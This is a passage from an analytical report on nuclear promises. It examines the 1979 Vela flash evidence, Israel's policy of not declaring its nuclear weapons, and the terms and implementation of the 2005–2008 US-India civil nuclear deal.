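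Wright and De Geer also calculate how unusual the 1979 signal would be among zoo signals, but they greatly overstate its rarity. Of 83 zoo signals, 39 were no brighter than about three times the 1979 flash, and three lasted longer than a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two fractions gives a probability of 0.017, or about one in 60, but they conclude that a signal with both properties should occur once in about 5,000 zoo events. Their better argument is that no zoo signal had a first pulse resembling that of a nuclear test, whereas both sensors recorded one in 1979.

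The first pulse rose more slowly than the one from a French test in 1974. Computer models can reproduce this slower rise with about eight tonnes of material around the bomb, which would be consistent with an explosion on a barge. But the fit depends on what the material was. A model with 100 tonnes of seawater around the bomb produced no first pulse. Wright and De Geer conclude that the satellite probably saw a nuclear explosion, though they cannot rule out a freak signal.

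### Sound in the ocean and iodine in sheep

De Geer and Wright's companion paper, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2018), examines possible evidence of an explosion from sources other than the satellite. The most important is an underwater sound. Deep water has a layer where sound travels most slowly. Sound waves that leave this layer bend back toward it, so they can cross an ocean without losing much energy at the surface or the seabed.

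At 02:43 Greenwich time, three American underwater microphones near Ascension Island, in the Atlantic, recorded a strong pulse. The US Naval Research Laboratory estimated from how the pulse had spread out in time that it had traveled about 10,000 kilometers. At 1.5 kilometers a second that takes about 111 minutes, so the sound began at about 00:52, within about a minute of the flash. The laboratory traced it to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, a South African possession about 2,200 kilometers southeast of Cape Town.

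The pulse's direction is harder to explain. It reached Ascension from the south-southwest, while the islands lie to the southeast. De Geer and Wright infer that it had bounced off an undersea ridge near the South Sandwich Islands. A White House official described a weak signal followed by a stronger one, which would fit a direct path obstructed by undersea mountains and a clearer reflected path. Such reflections are common, but the estimated location depends on this one having occurred.

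The laboratory and the Ruina panel also disagreed about how distinctive the sound was. The panel called the signals weak and counted 176 others above the background at one station in six and a half days. The laboratory estimated that the Ascension pulse was about 300 times as strong as the noise, and found nothing with the same features in the 30 days before it or the 30 days after. De Geer and Wright suspect the two groups were discussing different stations, or different signals at the same one. The laboratory's report, about 300 pages long, is still secret.

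Iodine-131, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, collects in the thyroid glands of grazing animals. Lester Van Middlesworth of the University of Tennessee had been testing thyroids from a Melbourne slaughterhouse for years. Samples from 22 October, 5 November and 12 November 1979 appeared to contain very faint traces of iodine-131. It has a half-life of about eight days, so only about 7 percent of the original amount would have been left by 22 October. When he measured the same samples again nine months later, the signal had gone, as expected if it came from iodine-131.

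A weather study found that air from near the islands could have reached southeastern Australia on 26 September, when about five millimeters of rain fell on large areas of sheep pasture. But the signal was small, and at first even Van Middlesworth did not believe it. He later put it at six standard deviations above background, while Harold Beck, an Energy Department scientist, put it at one. In February 1981 they and a Navy specialist agreed on 3.1, which random variation would produce about once in a thousand measurements. After French tests in earlier years, Van Middlesworth had found concentrations at least a hundred times higher. No other station in the southern hemisphere confirmed the finding.

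The sound is better evidence than the iodine because its timing matches the flash to within about a minute. But investigators searched many kinds of records after the event, which made some coincidences likely. They considered an aurora over Antarctica, a ripple in the upper atmosphere detected by a radio telescope in Puerto Rico, and radioactivity in New Zealand rainwater. The rainwater was a false alarm, and the Naval Research Laboratory itself dismissed the ripple. The light and the sound together still make a nuclear explosion the more likely explanation.

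### Who would have done it

None of this physical evidence shows which country was responsible. In October 1979 Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for nonproliferation, told a congressional committee that the United States had no evidence against South Africa and "an equal amount of evidence that Israel was responsible, i.e., none".

Officials suspected South Africa first. It was near the site and could enrich uranium, and two years earlier the Soviet Union had spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. A December 1979 study by the American intelligence agencies implied that South Africa had carried out the test. But Burr and Cohen report that nuclear specialists in those agencies thought South Africa lacked the skill to produce such a small explosion. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that his country had built six bombs, and said it had never tested one.

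The case against Israel rests on its greater ability to carry out such a test and on statements by officials and others. On 27 February 1980 Carter wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that the Israelis had tested a bomb at sea near South Africa. Stansfield Turner, his CIA director, later told Cohen that he had never taken the Ruina panel seriously and thought Israel the most likely culprit. Dan Raviv, a CBS correspondent, reported in February 1980 that Israel had carried out the test, relying on a book manuscript that Israeli censors had banned and on Eliyahu Speiser, an Israeli member of parliament. Anselm Yaron, an Israeli missile engineer at MIT, reportedly gave Ruina information that also implicated Israel.

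Nothing published shows how Speiser knew, and the State Department dismissed Ruina's report. South Africa did supply Israel with uranium, and Israel supplied South Africa with tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons. This exchange makes practical help with a test plausible but does not prove it. Foreign Policy's *Blast from the past* (2019) argues that Israel was the only country both willing and able to carry out a test. Burr and Cohen also think Israel probably tested a bomb but call the debate "open, somewhat inconclusive". After a 2019 conference of former officials, they noted that US government agencies never agreed on what caused the flash.

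### What a finding would have required

Carter had strong reasons to prefer an uncertain answer. The Glenn amendment, as it stood in 1979, required the United States to end economic and military aid to any country that exploded a nuclear device, other than the five recognized nuclear powers. The president could continue the aid only by certifying to Congress that ending it would seriously harm nonproliferation or endanger American security. If the government had found that Israel had tested, Carter would have had to cut off aid to Israel or justify to Congress in writing why he was continuing it.

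Israel and Egypt had signed their peace treaty six months earlier, and the accompanying American aid package included $3 billion for Israel. Burr and Cohen write that sanctions on Israel would have been "a political catastrophe". A test in the atmosphere would also have violated the 1963 test ban. Leonard Weiss, who worked for Senator Glenn, recalls a State Department official warning him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the event a nuclear test.

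Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the Ruina report a "whitewash, due to political considerations", but the evidence doesn't support a charge that strong. The panel's members were eminent scientists, the mismatch between the sensors was real, and the government spent heavily looking for confirmation. Politics may have had more influence on the question Press put to the panel. He asked about natural causes and false alarms, so the panel could find the evidence for a bomb inadequate without having to show what else had caused the signal.

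The verdict on the promise not to test is *not testable on open evidence*. Israel more likely than not broke the promise, because the event was probably an explosion and Israel is the country most likely to have caused it. But identifying Israel depends on secondhand accounts, and the Naval Research Laboratory report and other important papers remain secret. Science & Global Security's *Editor's Note*, published with the 2018 paper, calls for the release of all the records and for a joint international review. No other event gives comparable grounds for suspecting an Israeli test.

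In 2016 the United States promised Israel $38 billion in military aid over ten years. A nuclear test today would expose Israel to the harsher penalties of the 1994 version of the Glenn amendment. Those penalties apply only to later explosions, so a new finding about 1979 would not trigger them.

### Leaks, slips and declarations

Almost everyone already assumes that Israel has nuclear weapons, so whether it has kept its promise not to declare them depends on what counts as declaring. A reasonable definition is that a person entitled to speak for the state says publicly that Israel has the weapons, and the government stands by the statement. This excludes leaks, in which someone reveals the arsenal without authority, and slips, in which an official says too much and the government withdraws or reinterprets the remark.

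In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, leaked photographs and production details from the underground plant to the *Sunday Times*. Experts who studied them for the newspaper estimated that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons. Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome, seized him and took him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial, and he served 18 years. By prosecuting him, Israel signaled that he had revealed real secrets, but the government never confirmed what they were.

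Prime Minister Ehud Olmert came closer to a declaration in December 2006. In an interview with German television, he said that Iran aspired to nuclear weapons and contrasted it with America, France, Israel and Russia. The natural reading of his sentence is that Israel has the bomb, and nobody had more authority to declare it. But the remark was a slip, since his government rejected that reading at once. His office said that he had been describing responsible countries, not nuclear ones, and he repeated the non-introduction pledge in Berlin the next day.

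In November 2023, during the war in Gaza, a radio interviewer asked Amichai Eliyahu, Israel's heritage minister, whether Israel should drop an atomic bomb there. He said that was one of the options. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the remark was detached from reality and suspended him from cabinet meetings. Eliyahu then said he had been speaking metaphorically. He was a junior minister with no role in running the war, so he had much less authority than Olmert to speak about nuclear weapons. Netanyahu's rebuke concerned the use of a bomb and left open whether Israel has one. Several Arab officials treated the remark as an admission, but it too was a slip.

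Israel stayed silent about whether it has nuclear weapons in 2025, the year it attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. In June the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes yearly estimates of nuclear arsenals, still described Israel as not publicly acknowledging that it has nuclear weapons. In September the Associated Press asked the Israeli government about new construction at Dimona and got no answer.

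On this record, Israel kept its promise not to declare. Nixon asked about what Israel would do, and Israel jailed the man who leaked and disowned the ministers who slipped. Arguably it kept the promise only as worded, since Kissinger had hoped to stop an Israeli bomb from becoming an established fact, and most governments now treat it as one. The worst consequence American officials had feared from an acknowledged bomb was that Arab states would abandon the NPT. That did not happen while the bomb remained unacknowledged. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981, although it has protested ever since that Israel remains outside. No American law penalizes a declaration, so the consequences of breaking this promise would have been political.

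### The American side of the bargain

Besides keeping quiet, every American president from Bill Clinton to Donald Trump had signed a secret letter to Israel about its deterrent, Adam Entous reported in *The New Yorker* in 2018. His sources said Clinton's letter, connected with the 1998 Wye River peace talks, promised that American arms control efforts would not detract from Israel's deterrent capabilities. The letters reportedly did not mention nuclear weapons directly, but Israeli officials understood them as a promise not to press Israel to give up its arsenal while it faced threats to its existence. The governments have not published the letters, so it is uncertain what they commit a president to do.

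American officials also work under secrecy rules. In September 2012 the Energy Department issued a bulletin on releasing information about "the potential for an Israeli nuclear capability". The department later released a copy but blacked out nearly all the guidance. When a reporter asked President Barack Obama in February 2009 whether any country in the Middle East had nuclear weapons, he said he did not want to speculate. But in December 2006, days before Olmert's interview, Robert Gates told senators considering him for defense secretary that Iran was surrounded by nuclear powers, including Israel.

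Secrecy has also limited what officials told one another. An American intelligence committee correctly reported in December 1960 that Dimona would have a plant to separate plutonium and that the project was for weapons. According to *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024), every known American intelligence report from then until the late 1960s treated the separation plant as an open question. In 1974 the intelligence agencies concluded that Israel had already made and stockpiled a small number of weapons. Yet a 1978 State Department paper on countries that might build the bomb said there was no basis for deciding whether Israel had any. Its drafters may not have had access to the 1974 estimate or been allowed to use it.

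Nobody is known to have inspected Dimona since the American visits ended in 1969, but some monitoring would be possible from outside. Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas detectable in air samples. A 2018 study by Michael Schoeppner in Science & Global Security found that fixed detectors or sampling from aircraft could easily monitor the separation plant at Dimona. This would show whether Israel was still producing plutonium, but not how many weapons it had.

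### What Israel remained free to build

The promises put no limit on the size of the arsenal. SIPRI estimated that Israel had about 90 warheads in 2025, which it could deliver by aircraft, land-based Jericho missiles and possibly submarine-launched cruise missiles. Israel's 1969 promise not to deploy the Jericho lasted only three years.

Any such number is uncertain because outsiders do not know how much plutonium Dimona has made. Estimates of the reactor's power range from 26 megawatts, the original design, to about 150. The rule of thumb used for Cirus gives 6.5 to 37.5 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for one to six bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Vanunu's production figures, about 40 kilograms a year, are close to the top of that range. Israel may also have made fewer warheads than its plutonium allows.

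Recent construction at Dimona suggests that Israel intends to continue the program for decades. In February 2021, satellite photographs showed a new excavation near the reactor, about the size of a soccer field. In September 2025, the Associated Press showed newer photographs to seven specialists, who all thought the work was connected with Israel's suspected weapons program. Three thought it was most likely a new heavy-water reactor, given the site's size, location and multiple floors. The other four thought it could be a reactor or a plant for assembling weapons. A new reactor could replace the present one, which dates from the 1960s, and let Israel keep making plutonium without violating either promise.

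Until recently the public could see little of the site. A 1996 American law bars US companies from selling satellite pictures of Israel sharper than those available from foreign companies. For more than twenty years the government set that limit at two meters, so smaller objects were hard to make out. It lowered the limit to 40 centimeters in 2020, once foreign companies were selling much sharper pictures.

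### Can a condition work if nobody wants to find a breach?

The United States judged whether Israel kept its promises, and it had strong reasons not to find a breach. In 1977, two years before the flash, American officials asked Israel about its nuclear dealings with South Africa. Israel denied any cooperation on weapons but would not give a full account of its other nuclear dealings with South Africa, and Carter decided not to press the matter for the time being. Smith warned at the time that if awkward facts came out later, critics could accuse the United States of "indirect complicity".

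The objection is largely right about the promise not to test. When evidence of a breach appeared, a clear answer would have seriously harmed the government responsible for acting on it, so that government's failure to find a breach is poor evidence that Israel complied. Better evidence comes from people with less at stake, such as the Navy scientists who defended their analysis against the White House and the researchers who reopened the case decades later. They could examine the flash but had no power to make a finding under American law.

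The objection matters much less for the promise not to declare. A declaration would have been public, so an American president could not have hidden it. Washington also wanted silence for its own sake, so it had reason to object if Israel broke the promise.

The promise not to test may have affected what Israel did even if Israel broke it. If the 1979 flash was an Israeli test, Israel set off a small explosion at night in one of the emptiest parts of the ocean and apparently never repeated it. India and Pakistan, which had no such understanding with Washington, each announced a series of tests in 1998. But an open test would have given Arab governments a stronger motive to seek the bomb, so Israel might have acted the same way without any promise to Nixon.

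## What India was asked for, document by document, 2005 to 2008

The terms for India are written down in eight documents, from a joint statement in July 2005 to an act of Congress in October 2008, whereas historians have to reconstruct the 1969 understanding with Israel from memoranda. The eight documents differ in wording and legal force. Some bind India, while others bind only the American president or nobody.

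### The joint statement and the Separation Plan

*Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (Bush and Singh 2005) lists all of India's undertakings in one long sentence. Singh said India was ready to accept "the same responsibilities and practices" as other leading nuclear countries, and the sentence lists eight of them, from separating civil and military plants to continuing the halt to testing. Bush promised in return to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to change the international rules. Neither leader signed a treaty. Singh's wording, that India "would reciprocally agree", let India treat its steps as responses to American ones.

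On 29 July 2005 India's embassy in Washington described everything on the list except the separation and safeguards commitments as existing policy. The same day, Singh told parliament that his government "will not allow any fissile material shortages" to limit its strategic programs. *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide* (Levine 2015) reviews a history of the deal by the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry. Levine, who worked on the legislation as a Senate staff member, thinks Singh's speech left India little room to compromise and forced the United States to move toward India's position on many points.

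Negotiators finished the Separation Plan on 2 March 2006, during Bush's visit to New Delhi. Singh presented it to parliament on 7 March, and an update on 11 May named the reactors and gave dates. India would treat as civilian 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building. The plan largely followed Indian positions, according to Boese's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* in Arms Control Today. Days before Bush arrived, Singh had told lawmakers that India would offer reactors making up 65 percent of its capacity, and the United States accepted that figure. But Washington won its demand that safeguards, once in place, be permanent.

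*Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*, which India's Ministry of External Affairs published, calls the choice of civilian facilities "solely an Indian determination". It also lists the testing moratorium among the commitments that India had "already fulfilled in the last year". That is an odd way to describe a promise to keep doing something, and it suggests that India saw the moratorium more as its current policy than as an obligation to the United States.

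### The Hyde Act and the seven findings

American law still barred nuclear trade with India because it had a weapons program and only partial safeguards. The Hyde Act, which Bush signed on 18 December 2006, let the president exempt an agreement with India from the requirement of full-scope safeguards and waive the penalties for India's 1998 tests and its continuing weapons work. The act placed no duties on India, but it did not let the president waive the penalties for a future test.

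Before he could use these powers, the president had to determine that seven things had happened. The U.S. Code lists them. The 2012 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* records most of what India had done by 10 September 2008, when Bush made the determinations.

1. India had supplied a credible separation plan and filed a declaration of its civil facilities with the IAEA. India had sent the agency a copy of the 2006 plan on 25 July. A State Department official said that this counted as the declaration for the Hyde Act, though not as the declaration that the safeguards agreement itself required.
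2. India and the IAEA had completed every legal step short of signing an agreement for safeguards in perpetuity on the declared civil facilities. The agency's Board had approved the agreement on 1 August.
3. They were making "substantial progress" toward an Additional Protocol, which adds reporting duties to a safeguards agreement. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, reached that conclusion on 10 September, the day of Bush's determination.
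4. India was "working actively" with the United States for an early treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons.
5. India was supporting efforts to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from spreading to new countries. The State Department cited a letter of 18 August in which the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, Anil Kakodkar, expressed interest in supplying an international fuel bank.
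6. India was "taking the necessary steps" to secure sensitive materials and technology. These included enforcing export controls and adhering to the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a similar group for missile exports. India sent its letters of adherence on 8 and 9 September and did not announce them, as the Indian journalist Varadarajan (2008) reported.
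7. The NSG had decided by consensus to permit sales to India, as it did on 6 September.

Only the findings on the separation plan, the safeguards agreement and the NSG decision required completed steps. The finding on the Additional Protocol required only "substantial progress", so the president could make it before the IAEA Board had approved a text. The version the Board approved in March 2009 left out most of the standard provisions. The requirement that India be "working actively" on a fissile material treaty was even weaker. Talks at the Conference on Disarmament had made little progress for years, so India could support a treaty indefinitely while making more plutonium for weapons.

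The findings on enrichment technology and export controls described India's conduct in September 2008. The act does not require the president to make them again, but he must report to Congress every year on whether India is keeping its commitments. Bush's written determination, the White House's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State [and] the Secretary of Energy* (2008), states the first finding in the statute's exact words.

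The Senate adopted an amendment by Senator Tom Harkin that would have required the president to make an eighth finding, that India was fully helping to contain Iran's nuclear program. The final act instead made this a subject for reports and a goal of American policy. Another policy goal was to encourage India not to increase fissile material production at plants outside safeguards. When Bush signed the act, he said he would treat its policy goals and its ban on exports that would breach NSG guidelines as advisory. His officials, however, repeatedly assured Congress that the United States would follow those guidelines.

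### From the 123 Agreement to the suppliers' waiver

India and the United States announced on 27 July 2007 that they had agreed on the text of their cooperation agreement, known as the 123 Agreement after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs such agreements. It does not mention nuclear tests, but either side may end it for any reason on a year's notice. It repeats the Separation Plan's four American assurances about fuel. The United States would write fuel assurances into the agreement, help India negotiate a supply arrangement with the IAEA, and support an Indian fuel reserve to cover the lifetime of its reactors. If supplies still failed, the United States and India would convene friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom to restore them.

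The next step, an agreement with the IAEA, took another year because of Indian politics. Singh's government depended on the Left Front, a group of Communist and other leftist parties that believed the deal would draw India into an alliance with the United States. In November 2007 they let him open talks with the agency if he brought the result back to a joint committee. The government never did, and on 9 July 2008 the IAEA circulated the draft to its Board at the government's request. Four of the parties withdrew their support that day. Singh narrowly survived a confidence vote on 22 July with help from the Samajwadi Party, a regional party that needed an electoral ally. To make this support easier for the party's Shiite voters to accept, Levine recounts, the government said India would keep close relations with Iran, the opposite of what the US Congress had wanted. The IAEA Board approved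 the agreement by consensus on 1 August.

The NSG also decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the deal or demanded conditions. The first American draft, from March 2006, would have let a government sell to India only if that government was satisfied that India "continues to fully meet all" its nonproliferation and safeguards commitments. The second draft, which the United States revised after consulting New Delhi and submitted in August 2008, required members only to keep in contact and consult. On 5 August Howard Berman, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had written to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice that it would be "incomprehensible" for the United States to seek an exemption inconsistent with the Hyde Act.

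When the group met on 21 and 22 August, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland said in a joint statement that they had proposed changes. New Zealand's disarmament minister counted about 50 proposed amendments. Several countries wanted the exemption to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and to end if India tested a nuclear device.

Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister, answered them in a public statement on 5 September, during the group's second meeting. "We remain committed to a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing," he said. The day before, a spokesman for Singh's Congress Party had said that if the national interest required it, India was "ready to test not once, not twice but a hundred times". Mukherjee also promised that India would not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology, reaffirmed its policy of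 not using nuclear weapons first, and supported a fissile material treaty provided it was universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable. Several governments said afterwards that the statement had persuaded them, but the Congressional Research Service found no new commitment in it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the waiver on 6 September. In the *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008), members note steps that India has "voluntarily taken", including the moratorium, and adopt their new policy "based on" those steps. The policy lets them sell nuclear goods to India for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. The waiver has no clause ending it if India conducts a nuclear test. Any member can call for consultations, and the group's guidelines list a nuclear explosion among the possible grounds, but members must reach consensus to cut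 off supply jointly.

New Zealand declared that an Indian test would make the exemption "null and void". Ireland recorded its understanding that no member then intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology. These were national statements, and the waiver left each government free to hold its own position. The doubters got much of what they wanted on enrichment and reprocessing in 2011, when the NSG adopted criteria that reserve such technology for NPT members in good standing, which excludes India.

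### The vote in Congress

Congress still had to approve the 123 Agreement. Squassoni (2008), in *Frequently Asked Questions about India and Nuclear Trade*, thought approval that year highly unlikely because the law required 30 days of continuous session for consultation alone, and only about 15 remained before the planned adjournment. Congress waived the requirement, and the House approved the agreement by 298 to 117 on 27 September and the Senate by 86 to 13 on 1 October. Berman voted for it partly because Rice had promised him that the United States would press the NSG to ban enrichment and reprocessing sales to states outside the NPT.

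Congress had less leverage because the NSG had opened the market before Congress voted. A refusal by Congress would have kept out only American companies. France signed its own nuclear agreement with India on 30 September, the day before the Senate voted.

Bush signed the approval act on 8 October, and the agreement took effect on 6 December. The act barred export licenses until the president certified that India's safeguards agreement was in force and that its declaration of facilities was "not materially inconsistent" with the Separation Plan. President Obama certified both in February 2010 without giving his reasons.

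The table shows what happened to each undertaking. The wording comes from the joint statement, except in the last row, where it comes from the 123 Agreement. "Treaty" here means any agreement binding under international law.

| Undertaking | Wording | Legal force | Who decides whether India meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate civil and military plants | "identifying and separating civilian and military nuclear facilities and programs in a phased manner" | Political statement, carried out through India's own plan | India chooses the facilities; the US president judged the plan credible and must report material noncompliance to Congress |
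| Declare civil facilities | "filing a declaration" with the IAEA | Political statement; a treaty duty since the safeguards agreement took effect in May 2009 | The IAEA receives the declaration; the US president compared it with the plan |
| Accept safeguards | "taking a decision to place voluntarily its civilian nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards" | Treaty with the IAEA for facilities India lists; listing an Indian-built one is Indian policy | The IAEA, for listed facilities |
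| Additional Protocol | "signing and adhering to" one for civilian facilities | Political statement, then a treaty with the IAEA, signed in May 2009 | The IAEA |
| No tests | "continuing India's unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing" | Unilateral policy; a US statute sets American penalties for a test | India can end the policy; the US president and each supplier decide how to respond |
| Fissile material treaty | "working with the United States" for its conclusion | Political statement | The US president |
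| No spread of enrichment or reprocessing | "refraining from transfer" to states without the technology | Political statement of existing policy | The US president; other suppliers for themselves |
| Export controls | "harmonization and adherence" to MTCR and NSG guidelines | Indian law, plus letters of adherence | The US president, who must stop exports after a serious breach unless he uses an exception |
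| Safeguards on American supplies | "so long as the material or equipment remains under the jurisdiction or control" of India | Treaty with the United States | The IAEA; if its safeguards fail, the two governments must arrange a substitute |

### What the United States did not get

The United States and other governments had wanted three larger things from India at various times. The first was safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. American law had required these of buyers in India's position since 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had required them since 1992. India could not have accepted them without giving up its weapons program.

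The second request was that India stop making fissile material for weapons. The UN Security Council had called for this after the 1998 tests, and four of the five recognized nuclear powers had formally stopped. In September 2005 Robert Joseph, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a House committee that the United States still wanted India to curtail production but would "not insist on it for purposes of this civil nuclear initiative". Singh told parliament in August 2006 that India would not accept a moratorium.

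The third was a binding promise not to test nuclear weapons. India did not agree to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, and the NSG dropped the proposal to tie its waiver to testing.

Bush's officials argued that decades of refusing nuclear trade with India had not worked, that India had mostly been careful about its exports, and that it would be more useful as an ally against proliferation than as a target. Inspectors would also gain access to eight more reactors. Joseph called the result "a substantial net gain for nonproliferation". Nicholas Burns, the chief American negotiator, told senators that India had made nuclear trade the central issue of the new partnership. ElBaradei supported the deal as a practical step toward wider safeguards and denied that it gave India any new status.

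Critics thought India had conceded too little. Fred McGoldrick, Harold Bengelsdorf and Lawrence Scheinman wrote in Arms Control Today in October 2005 that India had offered "largely symbolic concessions" in return for access to the world market and acceptance as a nuclear power in practice. Robert Einhorn, a former official, told Congress that several of the pledges merely reaffirmed existing positions, as the Indian embassy had already said. Others feared the deal would weaken the NPT, because its non-nuclear members had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for the trade that India would now get while keeping its weapons.

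The critics' strongest argument concerned fissile material. India was short of uranium, and every tonne it imported for civil reactors would free a tonne of its own for weapons, an effect called fungibility. In December 2005 K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, publicly recommended declaring as many power reactors civilian as possible for this reason. The administration replied that India could already enlarge its arsenal with its own uranium, and that there was no evidence it planned to use the freed uranium for weapons. Both points may be true, but imported fuel still eased India's shortage.

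There is less evidence so far for the fear that the deal would weaken the NPT. China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, but Levine found in 2015 that no other country had cited the deal to excuse specific violations of nonproliferation rules.

It is hard to judge whether the United States could have got more from India. Levine thinks Mistry makes a strong case that domestic politics prevented Singh from conceding more, and the Left Front's revolt supports that case. But Joseph gave up the demand on fissile material within two months of the joint statement, so nobody found out what India would have done if Washington had held to it. On nuclear testing, other governments pressed for a binding condition, but the United States sided with India in seeking an exemption without one.

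### Are the safeguards permanent?

Even the demand that Washington won, safeguards in perpetuity, means different things in different documents. The Separation Plan says India may take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel stops and then, "Taking this into account", promises safeguards in perpetuity. The Hyde Act required a finding that safeguards would apply in perpetuity and made no exception for a loss of fuel supply. The preamble of the safeguards agreement mentions the corrective measures again and describes support for an Indian fuel reserve as part of the "essential basis" of India's consent.

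Officials read these texts in opposite ways. Kakodkar described the corrective measures in July 2008 as "unspecified sovereign actions", and said India would call a facility civilian only if it benefited from full nuclear cooperation. The State Department told Congress that India itself regarded the safeguards as perpetual for the purposes of the 123 Agreement. ElBaradei assured the IAEA Board on 1 August that the safeguards agreement's specific rules on termination override its general clauses, but he also said that IAEA safeguards are of indefinite duration and do not include the notion of perpetuity. Less than six weeks later, Bush made the finding of perpetuity anyway. The Hyde Act's wording gave him some latitude, because it requires perpetuity "in accordance with IAEA standards, principles, and practices".

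The dispute matters most for the reactors India built itself. Squassoni pointed out in 2008 that India cannot unilaterally withdraw imported items from safeguards, but that it had made the duration of safeguards on its own reactors depend on fuel supply. Bush's officials counted those eight reactors as the gain from the Separation Plan.

The fuel assurances have the same problem. Shyam Saran, a former Indian foreign secretary, said in February 2008 that the 123 Agreement entitled India to a reserve that would last the lifetime of its reactors, but under the Hyde Act a reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements". The United States had promised to help India find other suppliers if fuel ran out, yet Congress made it American policy to discourage other suppliers if the United States stopped exports under US law. The State Department reconciled the two by reading the promise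 as covering only disruptions that were not India's fault, which excludes a cut-off after an Indian nuclear test. When Bush sent the agreement to Congress, he said the assurances were political commitments without legal force.

Congress tried to settle these questions in the approval act by declaring that the United States understands the 123 Agreement to mean what the president and his officials had told Congress before 20 September 2008. The declaration may hold a later president to the State Department's answers, but India never agreed to them. By 2012, India had still not defined "corrective measures".

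## Separating civil from military facilities in India

Separation is the easiest of India's undertakings to check. The IAEA publishes a list of the Indian facilities under safeguards, with the date India offered each one, and anyone can compare it with the Separation Plan. It is harder to judge how much compliance matters, because India wrote the plan and decided for itself which plants were civilian.

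### How India drew the line

In the plan, India's Ministry of External Affairs described India as the only nuclear-armed state that had not begun with a dedicated military program. Its weapons work had grown out of research on nuclear power and was still part of "a larger undifferentiated programme". India therefore had no separate military sector and had to classify each plant as civil or military.

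In its separation plan, India considered each facility's type, activities and location, and how much its materials mattered to national security. The overriding test was whether inspections would harm national security. A plant in "a larger hub of strategic significance" stayed off the civilian list even if its own work was normally civil. Supplying electricity to the public grid did not make a reactor civilian. The plan defined a civilian facility as one that India "has determined not to be relevant to its strategic programme".

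India could leave a reactor off the civilian list because it might one day want the plutonium, even if the reactor sold all its power to households and factories and an outsider would probably call it civilian. Because India alone decided which plants were civilian, it could not break its promise by misclassifying a plant, only by failing to meet the plan's specific commitments on named plants and dates.

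The rule about strategic hubs helps explain why the plan excluded the two Madras reactors. They are at Kalpakkam, next to India's fast breeder reactors, which the plan also excluded. But location alone cannot explain the choice at Tarapur, where India kept two old American-built reactors under safeguards and excluded two newer and much larger ones of its own. The plan gives no reasons for individual reactors.

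### The plan against the IAEA's list

Whenever India offers another facility, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reissues the full list of facilities covered by their agreement as an addition to document INFCIRC/754. The August 2020 edition, *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020), has 29 entries. A facility comes under the agreement on the day the IAEA receives India's written notice, so if a plant is missing from that list, India had not offered it by then.

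India's largest commitment was to offer 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors for safeguards by 2014. (Nearly all power reactors are thermal, meaning that they slow their neutrons down, unlike fast reactors.) Four of the 14, Tarapur 1 and 2 and Rajasthan 1 and 2, were already under safeguards. Two were the Russian reactors then under construction at Kudankulam. The other eight were Indian-built 220-megawatt reactors at Rajasthan, Kakrapar and Narora.

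India listed the first eight reactors in October 2009, five months after the safeguards agreement took effect. It added Rajasthan 3 and 4 in March 2010 and Kakrapar 1 and 2 that December. It listed the last pair, Narora 1 and 2, on 12 December 2014, less than three weeks before the deadline.

The plan also predicted that the share of thermal capacity under safeguards would rise from 19 to 65 percent. India now reports a total capacity of 6,780 megawatts for the 22 reactors and 4,380 for the 14 under safeguards, which is 65 percent. But about 30 of those 65 percentage points come from Kudankulam's two large reactors, compared with 26 from the eight Indian-built reactors that Bush's officials presented as the gain.

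India shut Cirus on 31 December 2010, as promised. Canada had urged India to open the reactor to inspectors instead. Closing it ended plutonium production but left everything Cirus had already made outside any inspection. At a rule-of-thumb rate of ten kilograms a year, the reactor could have made nearly 50 kilograms of plutonium between the announcement of the plan and the closure.

Apsara was a small research reactor at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in Trombay, with a fuel core bought from France. India said it would be prepared to move the core out of the center and make it available for safeguards in 2010. In March 2014 it listed a "Nuclear Material Store at Tarapur", which may be where the core went. The list gives only facility names, so it doesn't show whether the core was moved there.

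India kept its commitments less well for the plants that handle fuel. By 2008, it was to offer parts of the Nuclear Fuel Complex in Hyderabad, which makes fuel for its power reactors. It listed six units there in October 2009, though it could hardly have done so earlier, since the agreement took effect only that May. It was also to offer spent-fuel storage pools at Tarapur and Rajasthan between 2006 and 2009. It listed the Tarapur pool in December 2012, three years late.

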